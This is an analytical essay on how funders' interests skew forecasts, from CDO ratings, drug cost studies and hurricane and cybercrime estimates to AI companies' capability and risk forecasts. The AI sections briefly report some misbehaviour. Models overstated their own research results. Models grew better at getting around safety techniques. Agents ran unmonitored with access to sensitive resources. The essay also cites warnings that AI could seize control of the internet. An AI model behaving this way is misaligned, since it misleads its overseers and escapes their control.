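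In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. About two-fifths held mainly mortgage securities, and slightly more held corporate loans. In a 2009 draft, they report that the agency's model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of the average pool, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The agency's AAA share was larger than its model's in 84% of cases. For the fifth of CDOs with the worst model results, the agency raised the share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

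Factors the models left out, such as insurance and the experience of the CDO's manager, explained almost none of the adjustments, although the agencies said their committees considered them. On average, the committees raised the worst model results and left the best ones alone. A committee that distrusted its model and moved extreme results towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend for project forecasts, would have lowered the best results too. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the adjustments seem to have made the ratings less accurate.

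The agency also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's published standard for AA. Allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

Griffin and Tang's companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compares two divisions of one agency, which is about as close as outsiders can get to the agency's private view. One division dealt with the banks and assigned the ratings, and the other monitored the CDOs afterwards. The study covers 355 CDOs that the monitoring division reviewed within six months. Both divisions used the same model, but the monitoring division assumed that defaults were more likely to happen together. It also judged the loans at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one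 notch better in only 9.9%. CDOs were more likely to be downgraded if the monitoring division had assumed more correlated defaults than the ratings division had.

The differences remained for pools that were already complete and for reports from before 2007, which suggests that neither changes in the pools nor a worsening mortgage market fully explains them. By the monitoring division's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had a AAA slice that failed the agency's own test, and the agency doesn't seem to have acted on this. The division that had to please the banks was more optimistic, which fits the conflict of interest well, although the two divisions may also have differed in skill.

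Banks could also choose between agencies. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* suggests that the agencies changed their ratings to win business, so the bias did not come only from banks choosing among honest opinions. It found that slices rated AAA by only Moody's or only S&P did better than slices rated AAA by both. If banks had just picked whichever agency happened to be more generous, the slices with a single AAA should have done worse. The paper also found that an agency's ratings went further above its own model's results when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

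### Whether a drug is worth its price

Health systems often decide whether to cover a drug by estimating its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. If a drug costs $30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs $60,000 per QALY. Much of this estimate is a forecast, because a drug's effects may last for decades and few trials run that long.

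Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, examined 8,192 published analyses, including 2,437 funded by drug, device and biotechnology companies. Most of the analyses found the treatment better but more expensive than the alternative, and among these the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) was 33% lower when a company had funded the analysis. That difference would lower an estimate of $60,000 per QALY to about $40,000, below the commonly used limit of $50,000.

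In analyses that relied on models, company-funded estimates were 35% lower. In analyses built on data from patients in a trial, they were 12% higher, which could easily be due to chance. There were only 596 of these trial-based analyses, so the true gap could lie anywhere from 20% lower to 58% higher, but a gap as large as the one in the models is unlikely. Companies may fund analyses mainly of treatments that really are good value, but that alone should produce a similar gap whatever method the analysts used. Xie and Zhou point out that modellers can choose their inputs from many sources, and that company-funded analysts tend to choose ones that favour the product.

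High technical standards did not remove the bias. The gap was 38% among analyses with the best quality scores and not significant among those with the worst. A reviewer can apparently check that a model is well built without noticing that its assumptions all favour one side. Companies can also leave disappointing analyses unpublished, so Xie and Zhou think the true bias could be larger than they measured.

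Some analyses compare one company's drug with another's, so general enthusiasm for new medicine can't explain which drug comes out ahead. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Every company-funded study found the sponsor's statin good value, even against competing statins. Two rival drugs can't each be the better buy for the same patients at the same prices. The studies covered different countries and patients. Those differences may explain some of the contradictions, but they can't easily explain why every company-funded study favored the sponsor's drug.

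### Exporters, importers and the yen

The Japanese companies in Ito's study also had opposing interests, and their forecasts leaned in opposite directions. Exporters and importers might have had different information, but Ito doubted this because the important news in currency markets is public. Exporters also reacted to recent movements in the yen much as other companies did, but their forecasts for the yen were lower by a mostly constant amount.

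Trading companies' forecasts are harder to explain. These companies earned only slightly more from imports than from exports, so a strong yen should have helped them less than it helped companies that mainly imported. Yet when forecasting more than one month ahead, they predicted a stronger yen than the importers did.

In the six-month forecasts, these leanings were small compared with the error the companies shared. The average company expected almost no change in the yen, but it rose by 12%. Exporters' and importers' forecasts were only about 2 percentage points apart, so adjusting for a forecaster's interest would have corrected little of the error.

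### Hurricane losses after Katrina

Insurers use computer models to estimate how much hurricanes will cost them. Until 2005, the models relied mainly on about a century of storm records. After four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004 and Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005, the three main modelling companies added "near-term" versions covering roughly the next five years. The largest company, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), raised its estimates of expected losses by about 40% in Florida, the Southeast and along the Gulf Coast.

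Only four hurricanes made landfall in the United States from 2006 to 2010, compared with the eight or nine expected from the long-term average of about 1.7 a year. Karen Clark, who had founded one of the three modelling companies and by then ran a competing consultancy, found that insured losses were well below all three near-term forecasts.

Five quiet years are only moderate evidence that the forecasts were bad. If hurricanes strike independently at the long-term rate, four or fewer would strike in about 7% of five-year periods. If the rate were 30% higher, this would happen in about 1.5% of them. Exactly four hurricanes are about four and a half times as likely at the long-term rate as at the higher one. The three companies' errors also count as roughly one observation, because the companies were forecasting the same storms.

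The way RMS produced its forecast is a better reason for suspicion. Paige St. John of the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* reported in 2010 that the forecast was based on a meeting of four scientists in a Bermuda hotel in October 2005, and that two of them no longer supported the result. In later rounds, RMS supplied a list of statistical models, and the experts weighted them by how much confidence they had in each. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who took part in one round, found that assigning the weights at random gave almost the same answer. The choice of models had therefore largely determined the forecast before the experts weighted them.

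It is less clear that RMS's customers wanted higher figures. Reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, could use them to justify higher prices. But ordinary insurers had to buy that cover and hold more capital, and when they asked to raise premiums, Florida's regulators required them to use models based on the long-term record. St. John estimated that the new model left insurers $82 billion short of what they now seemed to need.

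There was also a respectable scientific case for the forecasts. The Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995, and many researchers expected this to continue. In some years it did. Twelve hurricanes formed in 2010, for example, but none struck the United States as a hurricane. The modellers had just seen their older models underestimate Katrina, and people who have lived through a disaster often overestimate the chance of another. The forecasts suited reinsurers, but an honest overreaction to Katrina would have produced much the same numbers.

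### The cost of cybercrime

Companies that sell computer security have a simpler interest in bad news, because frightened customers buy more protection. In 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that businesses worldwide had lost $1 trillion in a year to data theft and similar crimes, and President Obama repeated the figure. ProPublica later reported that McAfee had extrapolated the figure from a survey of several hundred companies, and that some of the academics who had worked on the underlying study objected to it. A 2014 think-tank study that McAfee sponsored put the annual cost of cybercrime at between $375 billion and $575 billion.

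Even honestly run surveys can produce huge figures, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft explained in 2011. If researchers question 1,000 people to represent 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one respondent who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national total. Exaggerated answers don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Microsoft had an interest in the subject, since criminals often attacked its software, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

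In 2011 the security company Detica and the Cabinet Office estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, mostly through theft of companies' secrets. The Ministry of Defence then asked a team led by the computer scientist Ross Anderson for a more careful estimate. The team found that for many online crimes, criminals earned far less than everyone else spent on defence. The owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 made about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. The team recommended spending less on protection and more on catching criminals, a change that would not profit a security company. Commercial funding can't fully explain the high estimate, though, because a government department co-published it.

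The largest figures for the cost of cybercrime are still forecasts. Cybersecurity Ventures, which researches and publishes on the security industry, predicted in 2020 that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, about 9% of global output. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. That total comes mostly from Americans and omits the many crimes that go unreported, while the forecast also counts lost productivity and damaged reputations. Even so, the forecast is more than 600 times the FBI's total. Nobody measures the full cost, so the firm risks little by predicting too much.

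### From "too optimistic" to "useful to the payer"

Judging by these cases, commercially funded forecasts are better described as leaning towards what the payer can use than as systematically underweighting the downside. That description fits the rise in S&P's ratings, the statin studies and the yen forecasts, and it also fits cybercrime estimates, which overweight the downside. Most of the forecasts that companies pay for do underweight it, because most of those companies want to borrow, sell something or win approval.

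A payer doesn't always benefit from the most favorable forecast. An issuer gains nothing from a AAA rating that investors ignore, and a company would rather beat a cautious profit forecast than miss a flattering one. These limits may explain why the bias was small in ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, which investors could judge for themselves, and much larger in ratings of CDOs, which few investors could judge.

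The new description is also easier to misuse. Almost any error is useful to somebody, so the description only counts as a prediction if someone identifies the payer's interest before seeing the forecast. That interest is hard to identify for the hurricane models, because the same high figure helped reinsurers and hurt many of the insurers who bought reinsurance from them.

Some results fit neither description. S&P charges issuers, yet it rates bonds more strictly than an agency that charges investors. In the six-month yen forecasts, every group of companies underestimated a 12% rise in the yen by at least 11 percentage points. That rise was the downside scenario for exporters, but importers stood to gain from it.

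## AI companies' forecasts of capability

AI companies regularly forecast what their systems will be able to do and when. A bond issuer benefits from a good rating, but it is harder to identify which forecasts benefit an AI company. Fast progress appeals to investors and recruits, which should push the forecast dates earlier, but it may also bring regulation. A company that has promised extra precautions once its systems reach a certain capability level also has a reason to report that the systems fall just short of that level.

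Which scenario counts as the downside depends on the reader. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the work of developing AI while people choose the direction, or AI systems might design their own successors. For investors, the stall is the downside. Anthropic includes it "for completeness", calls it unlikely and gives no probability. For the public, Anthropic considers the stall the easiest of the three to adapt to. Treating a stall as unlikely suits a company that sells powerful AI, but someone who sincerely expected fast progress would write much the same thing, and these scenarios are harder to test than forecasts with dates.

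### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found in late 2025 that the wording of Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI varied. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it expected powerful AI "will emerge" by the forecast date, but wrote in the submission only that it "could emerge as soon as" then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an earlier essay that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Readers could reasonably take these statements to mean anything from a one-in-four to a better-than-even chance of powerful AI by that date.

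Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%. It also proposed treating Anthropic's forecast as clearly wrong if, by July 2027, AI systems obviously can't take over AI research, most other remote scientific work, or most remote office jobs.

That date is still seven months away, and AI has already met part of the description. Amodei's essay mentioned proving unsolved theorems, and *Live Science* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. AI looks much less likely to take over AI research by early 2027.

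Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to get a prediction that could be checked earlier. On that path, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a good engineer many months. Redwood itself expected AI to complete tasks that take about a day by the end of 2026.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the best public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. Redwood's rule of thumb is to halve such figures for real work inside an AI company, which gives about 13 hours. That is close to Redwood's forecast and far below the level that would be on track for powerful AI by March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives still lower figures, estimating that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

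Redwood's staff, however, underestimated the overall pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the date Anthropic predicted, that will be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement. Redwood gave a miss a 94% chance and assumed Anthropic gave it 50%, so a miss would favour Redwood's forecast by a little less than two to one.

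Forecasters can arrive at such early dates without a commercial motive. Redwood read the scenario *AI 2027* as placing AI of similar ability around September 2027, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI. At Anthropic, Redwood knew of nobody who expected powerful AI quite so soon except Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark, the company's most prominent spokesmen. But employees who own shares also gain from fast progress, so a difference in financial interest may not explain why the two spokesmen had earlier dates.

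### AI-written code and the research intern

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in "three to six months", and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool that February, Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's code. Anthropic reports that the share had passed 80% by May 2026. It was over 90% in September, according to Infobae's account of a securities filing.

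The forecast came true at Anthropic about a year after the latest date Amodei had given, which is a large error for a six-month forecast. Other companies probably took longer. But anyone who expected AI to remain a minor contributor was also wrong, because its share rose from a few per cent to over 90% in about a year and a half.

OpenAI's best-known dates for AI capabilities are goals. In October 2025, it said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the dates might be quite wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern.

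OpenAI both set this goal and judged whether it had met it, and people can disagree about what an intern should be able to do. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models to users. A human intern with that record would help a team that mostly monitors training runs but would be a burden to one that mostly writes serving code.

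A company can also put more staff and computing power into a goal it has announced, so meeting that goal is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than predicting someone else's results. But Google's employees were too optimistic about their own deadlines, even though they could influence whether they met them. By its own judgement, OpenAI avoided that mistake.

### Forecasters outside the companies

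Outsiders have more often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. It scored their short-term forecasts in 2025. For three questions, they had predicted AI's scores by mid-2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. For a fourth, they had predicted when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

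The superforecasters had given that date a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The organisers chose the questions in advance, so nobody selected these failures afterwards. But the questions are closely related, and one unexpected burst of progress could explain all four failures.

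A later group of forecasters did better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the group behind *AI 2027*.

| Question | When the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
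| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
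| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical and nuclear rating to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy rating to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void; OpenAI dropped the category |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and SWE-bench was the only test on which the median was too high. The probabilities for OpenAI's ratings were weaker. By the usual scoring rules, answering 50% each time would have done slightly better on the three questions that had an answer, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

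Some forecasters underestimated the reported scores on Cybench because they tried to account for AI companies' interests. They expected the companies to avoid reporting high scores in hacking contests, since these might attract scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. Other forecasters guessed too low because they didn't extend the existing trend.

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a neutral sample. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected this forecast about as well as those who didn't.

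### Capability, revenue and the wider economy

Even these enthusiasts forecast only about half the revenue that the three companies achieved, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

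A company can forecast AI's capability correctly and still be years early about AI's effect on the economy. Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but not how much more they produce with it. In the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Fortune* reported in December that a quarter of American businesses used AI.

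For Amodei's forecast about code to come true, AI has to be able to write the code, and engineers have to let it. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a comparable gain in useful output. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### How companies measure their own speed-up

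Anthropic's figures on its staff's productivity gains vary widely depending on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and by the third quarter more than 45 times as much, according to Infobae. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Anthropic's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that the fourfold estimate is probably somewhat high.

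Staff can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's best-known trial, from the period covered by its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them faster. AI has improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about speed today, but it still casts doubt on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (May 2026) criticised a different Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and judged that its results provided little evidence about overall risk.

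In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 groups, some nested inside others. One copy of Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy.

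The method is repeatable and harder to inflate than a casual estimate. But Anthropic owns the records and the judge, and it applies the scale itself. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that AI models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to have people regrade a sample. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just short of the "AI-led" grade in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into it.

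In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

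Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI is doing work that people used to do while each further improvement becomes harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed in a month. But people who read only the interview would have expected an acceleration that the lab's own index did not show.

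### METR's and Epoch AI's checks

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment.

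Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. That score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

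The baseline period also affects the result. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, just as METR's baseline period was starting. Anthropic's doubling is therefore measured against a period when progress was already fast.

METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of what METR had found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Share analysts who need to talk to managers face similar pressure, regardless of who pays them.

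The private evidence differed in one way from what Anthropic had published. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

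The gap is small, and the public statement was literally consistent with the private estimate. The statement also leaned towards slow progress, the opposite of what investors would want to hear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company close to such a threshold has some reason to prefer a description that suggests slower progress, which may help to explain the statement. But Amodei was publicly warning about acceleration by September, so the company can't have had a consistent policy of hiding it.

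Epoch AI's tests of independent research produced less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. In November, Epoch found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work.

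These findings are consistent with METR's, because a model that can't come up with a good research idea can still save researchers a lot of time by running their experiments. But the findings are a reason not to treat a doubling in pace as proof that AI can already do the researchers' jobs.

### Who pays for the yardstick

Epoch AI has had a conflict of interest of its own. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.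 OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that anyone cheated. But OpenAI's higher figure had already influenced other forecasts. AI Digest gave it to respondents as the latest score, and their median forecast of 40% proved almost exactly right. If they had been given 10% instead, their forecast might well have been lower and less accurate.

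Later progress has made the dispute less important. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI. OpenAI is also unlikely to have funded the benchmark to get flattering results, since its own models mostly failed it. OpenAI benefited because it could see the problems when its competitors could not, and because it announced its score before readers knew who had paid for the benchmark.

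In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of eight. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

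Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, even though this helped competitors. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of its own private code, so its models can be compared with one another, but competitors can't run the same test.

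Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He had led the 2020 research that made loss a standard way to predict the benefits of larger models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw problems with using it as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

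Both companies have an interest in which measure is adopted. A limit on loss would first restrict whichever company's models predict text best, and would matter least to a company whose strength is reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know enough about either company's unreleased models to say which company the proposal favours.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tests Kaplan's objection using models whose makers publish the trained parameters. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because a cap would give companies more reason to improve whatever it didn't limit.

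## AI companies' forecasts of risk

AI companies also publish assessments of the harm their systems might do, and they can benefit from either a low or a high forecast of risk. A low forecast reassures customers, investors and regulators, while a high one implies that the product is powerful and may encourage governments to adopt rules that suit the company.

### Ratings, warnings and probabilities

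Most of what the companies publish about future harm is hard for events to contradict.

| Publication | What it usually contains | Could events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Precautions the company will take once a model reaches a stated capability | No, though the company can break or rewrite the promise |
| System card | Test results for a new model | Only where it predicts how the model will behave after release |
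| Risk report | A rating such as "very low" for each kind of disaster | Rarely, because the words have no agreed meaning |
| Executive's estimate | A probability of catastrophe | Only if it has a deadline and a definition |
| Securities filing | A list of things that could go wrong | No, because "could" is compatible with any outcome |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), written for a model called Mythos Preview, is one of the more detailed risk reports. It covers the danger that a model acting on its own might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic assessed how likely the model was to try this and how likely an attempt was to succeed, then rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It gave no overall probability, so readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred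 or one in a million.

Some claims in the report are easier to check. For example, Anthropic predicted that its monitors would probably produce evidence of flagrant misconduct by models working inside the company.

A risk rating can rest on little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that its models posed very little risk through automating research. The models already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

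### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers when they talk about AI in general. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, with no deadline. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes this range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but a catastrophe on that scale need not mean extinction.

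Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), agreed with the researcher. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

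These figures could be consistent with a rating of "very low", because the April report assessed one model, while Amodei and Hubinger were talking about all AI, including future systems that may be far more capable. But if Hubinger is right, the risks from all the models of the next decade must add up to more than 10%, so some future risk reports should contain much worse ratings. If a company kept publishing "very low" while its staff kept estimating 10%, it would eventually have to explain the difference.

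Anthropic gave investors a third version in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. American companies file this document before first selling shares to the public. In the risk factors, a section listing what could hurt the investment, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

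*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and called the document unusually candid. Length is weak evidence of candour, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, which gives its lawyers good reason to include everything they can think of. The risk factors for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, also ran to about 50,400 words.

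Anthropic's public warnings have sometimes been more specific than its filing. Ortutay reports that in September Amodei warned that AI might be only six to twelve months from being able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. People will be able to check that forecast by September 2027. The related risk factor that Ortutay quotes from the filing, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", has no date.

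### The incentive to play risk down

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic substantially plays down the danger in its filing. In this reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem, and tries to look as much like a normal company as possible.

The filing suits an audience of investors. Human extinction is the worst outcome for the public, but it would make every investment worthless, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer another company's shares. A smaller accident that led to strict regulation would hurt Anthropic's shareholders in particular. Anthropic can therefore mention extinction with little risk of deterring investors, and has more reason to be careful about how it describes accidents that have already happened.

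The best reply to the charge that AI companies understate risk is that Anthropic has published facts that make it look careless. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists disclosures from the company's August 2026 report, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left that out. But outsiders can't tell what Anthropic did leave out, so one admission is limited evidence of how candid the report is overall.

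### The incentive to play risk up

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Its warnings also set it apart from competitors, since it courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety. *The State of AI* argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until it had to put its views in a document for which its directors and banks are legally responsible.

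Critics also say that companies exaggerate danger to obtain rules that burden their rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting small developers, who would suffer most from such a plan. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Such a slowdown could protect the leading companies' position, but it would also delay the growth their new shareholders were paying for.

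Marketing is a poor explanation for some of the warnings. A claim that AI might soon take over the internet advertises its power, but Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence is unlikely to help sell its products. The researcher who resigned had given up a job at the company that would gain from the publicity. Many of the warnings are probably sincere, since a company founded by people worried about AI tends to attract others who share that worry.

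A company that wanted to seem both powerful and trustworthy would describe AI in general as very dangerous and its own current products as quite safe. Anthropic has done roughly that, but an honest company that expected future models to be much more dangerous than today's would do the same. Knowing whether Anthropic raises its risk ratings before trouble occurs or only afterwards would help distinguish these explanations.

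### Security tests that reached real systems

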